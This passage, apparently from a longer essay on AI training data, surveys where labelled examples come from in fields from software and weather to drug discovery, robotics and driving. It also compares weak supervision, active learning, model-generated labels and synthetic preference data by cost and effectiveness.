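| Mathematics | Schools, universities and competitions | Answer keys, referees, proof checkers | Seconds for a checker, months for a referee | Up to a trillion tokens in one collection |
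| Weather | Governments | Later observations | Hours to days | Hourly global records since 1940 |
| Protein structure | Mostly public research funders | X-ray and similar experiments | Months or years | Over 230,000 structures |
| Drug binding | Drug companies and public funders | Imaging and binding tests | Days to months | About 25,000 in public, more inside companies |
| Drug response of cells | Biotechnology firms and non-profits | Gene activity after treatment | Days to weeks | 60,000 drug–cell combinations in one large dataset |
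| Robotics | Robot and AI companies | Whether the task succeeds | Seconds to minutes | About 11,000 hours in nine open datasets, over 500,000 at one company |
| Driving | Car and technology companies | Safe arrival, or a crash | Minutes for common situations, millions of miles for rare ones | Billions of miles, few serious crashes |
| Law, finance and management | Clients and employers | Expert opinion, sometimes a later result | Hours to years | Unknown, mostly private |

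### Examples left over from other work

Software had the most existing data to draw on. A repository holds a project's files and a record of every change to them. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, reports 28 million public repositories on GitHub, with over a billion saved changes and 500 million merged proposals a year. A training task, like the tasks in coding benchmarks, can be built from a single bug fix and the tests programmers wrote to catch their own mistakes.

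Few code changes on GitHub are clean enough to use, but there are so many that this hardly matters. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. They also believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their private code. If so, some examples now cost money even in software.

Mathematics had textbooks, lecture notes and competition solutions, which teachers and organisers wrote for students. The essay reports that Alibaba's Qwen team gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it written by models. Nobody has verified most of this text. The essay credits high-quality datasets with most of the progress in mathematics, ahead of larger models, but offers no experiment that separates the two. Volunteers have also written more than 200,000 theorems for the proof checker Lean, which has confirmed every one. The volunteers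 wanted a reliable library for mathematicians, and AI developers later found it useful for training.

Governments have paid for weather observations for more than a century because farmers, sailors and pilots need forecasts. The observations make a poor training set because balloons, ships and satellites measure different things in different places. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reprocessed decades of these observations into a consistent record called ERA5. A physics model makes a short forecast, a program adjusts it towards the measurements from those hours, and the next forecast starts from the adjusted version. ERA5 describes the atmosphere for every hour since 1940, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart.

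In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a network it had trained on 39 years of ERA5. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats the step on its own output to produce a ten-day forecast. At four states a day, 39 years contain only about 57,000 examples, but each consists of about 235 million numbers. GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. GenCast, a 2024 successor that produces a range of possible forecasts, beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97% of 1,320 combinations. ECMWF began running its own AI model as a regular service in February 2025.

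ERA5's labels are partly observed outcomes and partly a physics model's estimates. They are mostly estimates where there were few instruments, as over the southern oceans in the 1940s. GraphCast's training data begin in 1979, after satellites had filled many of the gaps.

The labels for protein structure were far more expensive. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. To find the shape, a laboratory typically grows crystals of the protein and scatters X-rays off them. Since 1971 researchers have deposited these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). It held 10,000 by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014, and now holds more than 230,000.

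*Impact*, a page from the Protein Data Bank's American branch (RCSB PDB), estimates that replacing the archive's more than 200,000 structures would cost over $20 billion, assuming $100,000 each. A 2017 analysis put the figure at $12 billion, and RCSB PDB now gives more than $23 billion. These totals are only as reliable as the assumed price per structure. Keeping the data costs about 1% as much as determining the structures, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, a history of the archive.

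DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 protein structures. Every two years, the CASP contest tests such programs on structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best score was about 40 out of 100 in 2016, about 60 in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, and 87 in 2020 with AlphaFold2. The archive grew by less than half in those four years, so new structures explain little of the improvement. AlphaFold2 needed the archive, which had been large for years before anyone had a method that could make full use of it.

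### Drug discovery

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists want to predict which molecules will attach, where and how strongly. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) quotes Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who says that no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank yet exists for proteins with drugs attached. Each new label needs an experiment on a specific protein and compound.

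OpenBind, a British consortium, is trying to create that archive. The University of Oxford, a member, says the project will produce more than 500,000 structures and binding measurements in five years, 20 times all the public data from the past half-century. That implies the existing public data contains about 25,000 examples.

OpenBind's first release, in May 2026, has X-ray images of 699 compounds attached to a protein from the virus EV-A71 and binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). Diamond says the team made 800 measurements in seven months, and that datasets of this size used to take years. Even counting each image and binding strength separately, the total is 1,300, or about 190 a month, while the five-year target requires more than 8,000 a month. The government's £8 million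 grant would cover only £16 for each of 500,000 items, so OpenBind will need much cheaper experiments, much more money or both.

In August OpenBind released 717 more structures and a general model, OpenBind-0, trained on the PDB. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that at least one of the model's 25 best predictions placed the molecule correctly 92.2% of the time for the EV-A71 protein, 28.2% for the protein FatA, and below 8% for proteins from the dengue and Zika viruses. The dengue and Zika proteins are flexible and look little like those in the training data. Further training on structures of the same protein helped in some cases but not others, so a few hundred examples per target may not be enough.

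Drug companies already have much of the missing data but keep it private. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*, a company announcement from September 2026, describes a workaround called federated learning. Each company trains a shared model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the model, so its records never leave. Training on more than 20,000 private structures raised the share of high-quality predictions from 36% to 52%, and the shared model beat every model trained on a single partner's data. Apheris sells the service, so the figures need outside confirmation. A second project, with AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, is using the approach to predict binding strength, and its final models are expected in early 2027. It also uses records of compounds that failed to bind, which developers can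 rarely obtain.

Other groups are paying for new measurements:

- LIGAND-AI, a European partnership led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium, has more than €60 million for five years, according to Abcam (2026), one of its members. It plans billions of data points on thousands of human proteins. EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data* quotes a researcher who says that such data "just don’t exist at the moment" for the neglected ones.
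- A-Alpha Bio (2026) runs a subscription dataset on antibodies. Each of its five founding members will receive about 28 million binding measurements a year.

Better methods can make up for some of the shortage. The OpenDDE Project's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) claims that an open model now matches IsoDDE, a private system from Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs, at predicting structures. It attributes this to changes in the model's design, changes in how it computes each prediction, and more data processing.

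Predicting what a drug does to a whole cell requires different experiments, in which researchers treat cells and measure which genes become more or less active. The largest public collection of 2025 was Tahoe-100M, which has 100 million cells and 60,000 drug–cell combinations across 50 cancer cell lines, according to Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025). That is about 1,700 cells per combination. For a model that has to predict the response to a new drug, the number of combinations matters more than the number of cells.

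Even 60,000 overstates the variety. *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations* (2026) points out that Tahoe-100M tested several cell lines together in the same well (a small dish). If someone adds slightly too much of a drug to a well, every cell line in it shows the same error.

The next collections will be larger. In January 2026 Tahoe Therapeutics, Arc Institute and Biohub announced one with more than 120 million cells and 225,000 combinations of a drug and a patient's cells. Tahoe Therapeutics separately raised $30 million to cover a million combinations, which would come to $30 each if all the money went on data. The sequencing company Illumina (2026) plans an atlas of five billion cells over three years. It is switching 20,000 genes on and off in 250 cell types, for ten million combinations, and has sequenced more than 150 million cells so far.

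### Recording people for robots

The internet has many videos of people folding shirts, but they don't record how hard the fingers pressed or how a robot's joints should move. The usual way to get this data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the robot's movements and camera footage.

Recording robot demonstrations by teleoperation is slow. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that it takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, compared with 45 minutes when one person films their own hands. People also work faster without a robot, so the number of recorded attempts rises from 38 to 214. In *DexViTac* (2026), a demonstration took an average of 112 seconds by teleoperation and 14.5 seconds with a device worn on the hand.

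*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports industry estimates for China, which it describes as rough, of 500 to 1,000 yuan per hour for teleoperation and 100 to 200 yuan per hour for first-person video. People who film themselves at home earn $1 to $15 an hour, usually only for footage that passes a check. Some don't know how companies will store or share the video of their homes.

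The largest open teleoperation dataset, ABC-130K, has 134,806 recordings (3,553 hours) of two-armed robots doing 195 tasks (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*). At the Chinese rates and about seven yuan to the dollar, recording it would cost roughly $250,000 to $500,000, excluding the robots. An earlier open dataset, AgiBot-World, has about 3,000 hours but used a robot that costs $30,000. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) pooled nine open datasets into just over 11,000 hours, about a third of it from simulation.

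These hours don't yet produce dependable robots. When Allshire and colleagues compared model designs on a private set of 7,000 hours, the best design for each task succeeded 73.5% of the time at throwing bottles into a bin, 34.7% at loading a dish rack and 2% at turning mugs upright. Checking performance also takes effort, because the models' loss on held-out demonstrations had no significant relation to how well the robots performed, so the team ran 50 real trials for each task.

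The robotics company Generalist collects on a different scale, using cheap wearable devices instead of robots. Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, describes pretraining on over half a million hours of people's movements, followed by about one hour of robot data per task. At the Chinese rates, that many hours would cost around $7 million to $14 million as first-person video and $36 million to $71 million by teleoperation. (Generalist doesn't give its own costs.)

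| Generalist's model | Average success on selected tasks |
|---|---|
| GEN-0 design without pretraining | 19% |
| GEN-0 with pretraining | 64% |
| GEN-1 | 99% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the value of the data, because they compare the same design with and without the data. GEN-1 had more data than GEN-0, but Generalist also added reinforcement learning and other changes, so the improvement between them has several causes. The company chose the tasks, which include folding boxes and packing phones, and says that others it tried fell short of 99%.

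### Driving

Self-driving had plenty of data on common situations from the start, but data on rare ones took much longer to collect. Any car with cameras records thousands of lane changes and red lights, and the driver's steering and braking serve as labels at no extra cost.

Proving that a car is safe requires enormous mileage because fatal crashes are so uncommon. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With no fatal crashes at all, the 3/n rule used earlier for missed cancers gives:

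3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If a software update changes how the car behaves, the miles driven before the update no longer count in full.

Google began its driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By mid-2025 its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Tesla had recorded far more driving, including billions of miles by customers using its driver-assistance software. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted a million robotaxis by the following year, but the company's first public rides began only in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Having the most miles therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will be the first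 to remove the driver, though this comparison can't isolate the effect of data because the companies also differed in their sensors, maps and caution about where to drive.

One rare event can set a company back. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet. Data from millions more miles of ordinary traffic would have done little to prepare the car for a person beneath it. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the service would need.

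### Private professional records

Lawyers, bankers and managers produce huge numbers of documents, but outsiders see mainly the finished or official ones. Harvard's law library has put more than six million American court decisions online. But memos advising clients to settle, contract drafts and the reasons for rejecting a clause stay in the law firm's files, protected by its duty of confidentiality. The essay on training data describes the same gap in science, where published papers omit most of the failed experiments and discussions behind them.

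Public documents still need expert labels. In 2021 a group of lawyers and law students released CUAD, which marks more than 13,000 important clauses in 510 contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. The group estimated that the work would have cost over $2 million at lawyers' rates. A model trained on CUAD can learn to find a clause that limits liability, but not to judge whether the client should have accepted it.

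Records of how managers work become public mainly by accident. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, US regulators published about half a million emails from some 150 employees, and researchers have used them ever since. Software companies can see more of this work. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google knows how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, and could train models on that behaviour, though they expect internal politics to slow the company down. Such logs would record what a user did with a budget, but would seldom include evidence of whether the budget was good.

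The outcome may remain disputed even when all the records are available. Suppose a company buys a rival and its profits rise over the next three years. The managers credit the purchase, while critics point to a growing market, and no one can rerun those years without the purchase. By contrast, a software developer with two possible fixes can test both.

Laboratories therefore mostly hire professionals to write new tasks. The collections whose size is public, such as OpenAI's GDPval benchmark and Mercor's training project, hold only one or two thousand tasks each. The public doesn't know how many law or finance tasks the laboratories buy privately.

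### Did the data or the money come first?

The people who contributed to the inherited collections weren't trying to train AI. The PDB opened in 1971, and GitHub launched in 2008, 13 years before OpenAI released Codex, an early coding model. These dates count against the idea that AI reached software early because software is valuable, and that the abundance of code didn't matter.

Commercial value also does not explain why AI advanced faster in mathematics than in drug discovery. Few customers pay for proofs, whereas a successful drug can earn billions of dollars a year. Laboratories valued mathematics as a test of reasoning, but drug companies had stronger and longer-standing financial reasons to want better predictions. Their spending produced a great deal of data, but they did not share it with one another.

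Money matters more once a field has used up the free data it started with. Kourabi and Patel report that coding environments are in the highest demand, although coding already had the most free data. Laboratory staff write code all day, so they can judge the results and benefit from them directly. Commercial interest therefore probably widened the lead that public code had given coding.

In robotics and driving, the commercial interest came first and companies had to collect the data themselves. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced 270,000 hours of recordings under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but the company added at least 230,000 more over the next five months. At that pace, it would have matched all of ABC-130K in under three days. Waymo took eleven years to reach a public driverless service. A company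 can get more recordings of box packing by hiring more people, but it can't collect data on rare crashes that way. A dropped box also does far less damage than a crash, so a robot can start useful work at a lower standard of reliability than a driverless car.

### Where the pattern breaks down

Stock prices are hard to profit from reliably, even though they do well as training data on all four questions. Exchanges record them anyway, later prices check every forecast automatically, sometimes within seconds, and the records go back decades. But traders who discover a pattern act on it, which moves prices and weakens the pattern. The four questions leave out how far the inputs determine the answer. The present state of the atmosphere largely determines tomorrow's weather, while today's stock prices are little help in predicting tomorrow's.

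Cell biology may be another case of ample data and slow progress. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models that predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes, three of them simple reference methods. The complex models didn't consistently beat the simple ones. In one test on cells from new donors, every model's predictions correlated above 0.9 with the real changes in gene activity. But each model's list of the 50 genes predicted to change most had only about a 35% overlap with the true list.

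More data sometimes made the predictions worse. Mao and colleagues added one of two datasets from the same earlier study to the models' training data, then tested the models on another laboratory's experiments with the same kind of cell. Adding one dataset improved the average result on all six measures, while adding the other worsened it on all six. Differences between experiments may have obscured the biological effects. The screens in these tests are smaller than Tahoe-100M, so much larger and more uniform collections could still give a different result.

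Fast progress with scarce data is harder to establish. Generalist says its newer model, GEN-1.5, can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, but only after pretraining on an enormous collection of other movements, so only the data for the new task are scarce.

Professional work looks like a stronger exception. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, graders judged the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as good as or better than a human expert's in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5, released four months before GPT-5.2, was about 39%. No large public archive of legal memos or financial models appeared in between, but the laboratories were buying private tasks the whole time. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-5.2 improved with little new data or a lot without knowing how many similar tasks the company bought. GDPval's graders also judge a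 finished document, not whether the client won the case or the investment made money.

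## Ways to need fewer human-made examples

Experts' time is expensive, so developers have looked for ways to get more labels from each hour of it, or to have a model make the examples instead. How well either method works depends on whether a person or a model can already give the right answers.

### Rules in place of labels

An expert who labels thousands of sentences often applies the same few rules of thumb. In weak supervision, she writes these rules as short programs, and a computer applies them to every example. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for combining such rules. One of its uses was to find statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease. A simple rule returns "true" if the word "causes" appears between the chemical and the disease, "false" if the disease comes first, and nothing otherwise. Another rule looks up the pair in a database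 of known effects.

The rules often conflict, and there are no labels to show which is more reliable. Snorkel estimates their reliability from how often they agree, much as Dawid and Skene did for annotators. Three rules are enough to show the idea. Count each verdict as +1 or −1, and suppose that rule i is right with probability a_i, on true and false cases alike, and that the rules make their mistakes independently. The average product of two rules' verdicts is then:

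E_ij = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

This can be solved for the first rule:

(2a_1 − 1)² = E_12 · E_13 / E_23

Suppose rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of sentences, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives average products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so if the first rule is better than guessing, it is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the second rule and 70% for the third. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one gives wrong estimates when two rules tend to fail on the same sentences.

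Snorkel then trains a model on the combined labels, and the model can learn to recognise wording that none of the rules covers. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times as fast with Snorkel, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than those from seven hours of hand labelling. In other tests, models built with Snorkel performed within 3.6% on average of those trained on large hand-labelled sets. Changing a definition is also easy, because the expert can edit the rules and run them again.

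Critics later showed that training on 50 correct labels often worked as well as weak supervision. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the usual tests were too easy. On four of six older tests, ordinary training caught up with weak supervision after fewer than 200 correct labels, but sorting bank customers' questions into 77 kinds took more than 1,000. For another test, detecting eight kinds of unfair clause in websites' terms of service, a law graduate student wrote the labelling rules using 24 labelled examples. A model trained on the rules' labels and then on 200 correct ones stayed about 5% ahead of a model trained on the 200 alone.

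Weak supervision can't supply knowledge that the rule-writer lacks, and developers still need correct labels to test the result. *SALUS* (2026) uses weak supervision to find wrong answers in database-query benchmarks, which would be too expensive to check entirely by hand. It tests the method on 298 human-verified tasks.

### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, experts label the cases likely to improve the model most. A model trained on a small labelled set first scores all the unlabelled cases. A program selects a batch of cases for which the model's predictions are uncertain, ideally without near-duplicates, and an expert labels them. The developer retrains the model and repeats the cycle.

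The largest reported saving comes from Google's advertising business. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) fine-tuned two small language models to recognise ads that break the company's policies, such as clickbait. The usual training set had about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. For a much smaller set, a language model gave every ad a provisional label, a program found pairs of very similar ads with different labels, and experts labelled those pairs. After five or six rounds, the experts had labelled about 400 training examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, plus another 250 and 150, respectively, for evaluation. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

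| Task | Weights in the model | Trained on 100,000 crowd labels | Trained on selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The experiment changed both the choice of ads and the people who labelled them, so it can't show how much the selection contributed. The crowd workers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, which suggests better labels explain much of the gain. Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat the crowd's only when the experts agreed with each other at a kappa above 0.8. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which they give no detailed results.

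Comparisons with random selection show smaller and less consistent savings. In a study of car-window seal design, *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), 15,000 selected labels gave as good a fit as 30,000 random ones, though the average error was not always lower. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) reports that, with medium and large labelling budgets, active learning beat an improved form of random selection on one set of 3D medical scans. Most of its losses came with the smallest budget, partly because it had rarely selected the adrenal glands.

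Selected labels are also unsuitable for testing, because they cover mainly borderline cases and show little about how the model handles ordinary ones. The project therefore needs a second set of labels for testing. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies of machine learning for monitoring wildlife, mostly from photographs and sound recordings. Hardly any of the studies counted the cost of the second set, and many didn't compare their method with random selection. Most also used existing labels from finished datasets, so they didn't measure how much longer an expert may take to label a borderline recording. For mammograms, choosing the most informative scans doesn't shorten the wait for each woman's outcome.

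### Labels from language models

In Hartmann's pronoun experiment, the best language model gave more accurate labels than a majority vote of trained annotators. A developer also needs to know whether a model's labels make good training data. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the task of detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments.

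The researchers collected 277,902 comments from the accounts of six political parties and used a language model to pick out 25,974 about immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these. The human training set was 3,800 comments, each labelled by one worker. The other 1,200 were each labelled by three or six workers and used for testing and for deciding when to stop training. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, labelled the whole pool.

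The researchers then trained small classifiers, which only sort comments into categories, on different sets of labels. They used four pretrained models and ran each experiment ten times. The table shows the average macro F1 on the human-labelled test comments.

| Source of training labels | Number | Cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, random selection | 530 | $44 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 | 0.695 |
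| People, active learning | 530 | $44 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.714 |
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Own hardware | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.739 |

Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the full pool beat those trained on the human labels in three cases out of four, and the labels cost less than a tenth as much. The table shows the most successful of four active-learning methods. None of these methods reliably beat random selection across all the experiments, perhaps because the first language model had already removed the irrelevant comments.

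The $316 figure overstates the cost of the human training labels, because it divides the total equally among the 5,000 comments although the test comments had several annotators each. The workers made 8,150 judgements, of which only 3,800 were for training. Dividing the $416 total by judgement puts the training labels at about $194 and the test labels at about $222. A project that used GPT-5.2 for the training labels but still paid workers for the test labels would spend about $250, which is only about 40% less overall, even though the training labels would be about seven times cheaper.

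The human labels were also rather noisy. Judging by the pay for the main round, workers spent under ten seconds on each comment, and the pairwise kappa between them was only 0.47. An expert who relabelled 120 test comments agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them, so the test labels were more reliable than the training labels. More careful annotators might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

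The way the researchers asked the question also mattered. In a pilot, people asked directly whether a comment was anti-immigrant agreed little better than by chance, with a kappa of 0.175. The researchers split the question in two, asking whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed the group negatively. GPT-5.2 marked 30.2% of the pool as hostile when asked the single question and 21.8% when asked the two, which is close to the 21.7% share in the human test set.

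All versions of the language models still flagged comments about border control far more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when wrong, with confidence above 90% in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence decisions would therefore miss more of the mistakes. The study covers one task in one language. The researchers had also used an earlier set of GPT-5.2 labels to choose the 5,000 comments, which may have affected the scores.

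In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of data-centre hardware, fine-tuning on human labels still gave an accuracy 6.2 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on a model's labels for the same images. The labelling model had assigned some irrelevant photographs to a category of hardware, and the fine-tuned model learned those mistakes. However, the human annotators had seen a model's suggestions, and the researchers ran the experiment only once.

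People and models can also share the work. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labelled images and text, and another estimated how likely each label was to be wrong. People then checked the most doubtful labels. This saved up to 90% of the human labelling cost, and on most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of those trained on human labels alone. Using a different model to estimate the errors usually worked best, probably because a model tends to miss its own mistakes.

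### Copying a stronger model

Training a small classifier on GPT-5.2's labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2025) combined distillation with active learning by having a small model choose which texts a language model should label. The small model needed up to 80% fewer examples than it did when texts were selected at random.

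Training examples made by a model can cost less than a cent each. In *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), GPT-4o's worked answers to school mathematics problems cost $0.0023 each, and its judgements of which of two answers was better cost $0.0011 each. The mix of the two also affected performance. Training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them worked answers and the rest comparisons, did about as well as training on 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them worked answers. With fewer than 1,000 examples, worked answers alone were best.

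Distillation helps a smaller company catch up, but the smaller model also inherits the larger model's mistakes and gaps. A laboratory whose model is already the best in a domain has no better model to copy.

### What the same money buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked in *Human or Synthetic?* whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or synthetic examples. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights to give helpful replies and to summarise Reddit posts. Each training example was a pair of answers with one marked as better. For the synthetic examples, a small Llama-based model wrote a conversation or post in the role of a random person, then produced two possible answers. A larger Qwen model compared each pair 32 times, with the order shuffled, and the answer it chose most often was marked as better.

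The researchers first trained each model to produce the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation, which also uses the rejected ones:

loss = −log σ(β · Δ)

Δ = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here x is the request, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage. Δ is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

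Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on an earlier crowdsourcing project. A synthetic comparison cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. About 99% of the synthetic cost went on judging the pairs after they were written.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic examples, helpfulness | Synthetic examples, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
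| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Another model compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test requests. Synthetic data gave better results at every budget where the researchers tried both kinds. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the results levelled off or got worse. The Olmo model's win rate for helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the budget rose to $1,000.

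Spending $1,000 on human data had almost no effect on helpfulness, but spending $13,000 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never matched the best synthetic result. Training on a few hundred human examples cut the Qwen model's win rate from 0.41 to about 0.2, and it took about 6,000 examples to bring it back up. Mixing human and synthetic data generally did worse than using the better of the two alone.

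The comparison favours synthetic data in some ways. The price of a cent or two leaves out the other people's work that the generator and the judge had already learned from. The synthetic conversations also imitated the format of the dataset that supplied the helpfulness test. But human data from that dataset still did worse than the synthetic data, so the format can't explain the whole gap. A model judged the final answers, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 66% to 78% of a small sample, about as often as they agreed with each other.

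The results cover small models, one small generator and ordinary requests that most educated people could judge. A stronger generator might raise the point at which synthetic data stops helping. The possible saving is much larger for an accountant's task that costs $1,100, but a cheap judge may not know which answer is correct.

### Examples that pass a check

When a program can check the answer, a developer can rely less on a model's opinion. The model makes many attempts, and the developer trains it on those that pass. If an attempt costs five cents and 2% pass, each correct solution costs $2.50. At a pass rate of 0.1% it costs $50, and if no attempt passes, the method produces no training examples.

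In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a method that trains a language model on its own explanations. The model explained its answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and the researchers kept the explanations that led to the correct choice. When the model chose wrongly, they gave it the correct choice and asked for an explanation. After several rounds of training, it answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% when trained on the answers alone. STaR saved people from writing explanations, but it still needed a dataset that included the correct choices.

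In software, developers can generate the tasks as well. SWE-smith, which Yang and colleagues released in 2025, introduces bugs into working projects. If a test that used to pass now fails, the broken code becomes a task and the project's existing tests become the grader. This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, more than twice as many as SWE-rebench collected from real code changes. Yang and colleagues then trained an open model on a stronger model's attempts at these tasks, and it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for an open model at the time.

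SWE-smith still needs projects whose programmers wrote good tests. Banerjee and colleagues mention later systems that generate more of the environment. In one from 2025, AI agents write whole software projects and their tests. Another, Agent World Model (2026), creates working tools backed by databases for agents to practise with. These systems can supply far more practice than experts could write. But if a model is wrong about how companies record returns, it may put the same mistake into the software, the task and the test. A wrong solution would then pass, and only someone who knew the work would notice the mistake.

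### Lost variety and repeated mistakes

Generated examples tend to resemble one another. Banerjee and colleagues gave their generator a different personality for each conversation, but it still reused a few stock openings. They discarded any text containing a five-word phrase that appeared in more than 5% of the collection. This and their other filters removed about half of what the model had written. The remaining examples were more varied, but they all came from one generator and one judge, which probably explains why adding more of them stopped helping.

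The loss can build up when models learn from other models' output. A random set of 60,000 retinal photographs has about a 5% chance of missing the rare form of bleeding. Suppose a model trains on that set and generates 60,000 new photographs, showing each form as often, on average, as its training data did. The next model trains only on those new photographs and generates another 60,000, and so on. Once a set lacks the rare form, no later model can produce it. By the tenth set, there is about a 60% chance that the form has disappeared.

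Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse and showed that rare cases disappear first when models train repeatedly on generated data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment discarded the real data at each step. When they kept the real data and added the generated data to it, performance didn't collapse. In the retinal example, any real photograph of the rare bleeding would stay in every training set. This helps a developer who has the real data, but not with cases that nobody has collected.

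Repeated mistakes are harder to deal with, because more labels from the same model only reinforce them. Using several different models can expose some errors, but in the hate-speech study both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 flagged too many border-control comments. A small human-labelled test set, with results broken down by topic, revealed the problem. A program's check can also remove wrong examples, but it can't supply missing kinds of example, such as harder problems when the model has attempted only easy algebra.

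### Learning from products in use

Companies can also learn from what their customers do. In 2024, Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data* estimated that ChatGPT was producing about 10 billion tokens of answers a day, and that OpenAI could eventually generate a trillion a day for training at a cost of at least $5 million. So OpenAI had enough text even then, but most of those answers came with no record of whether they were right.

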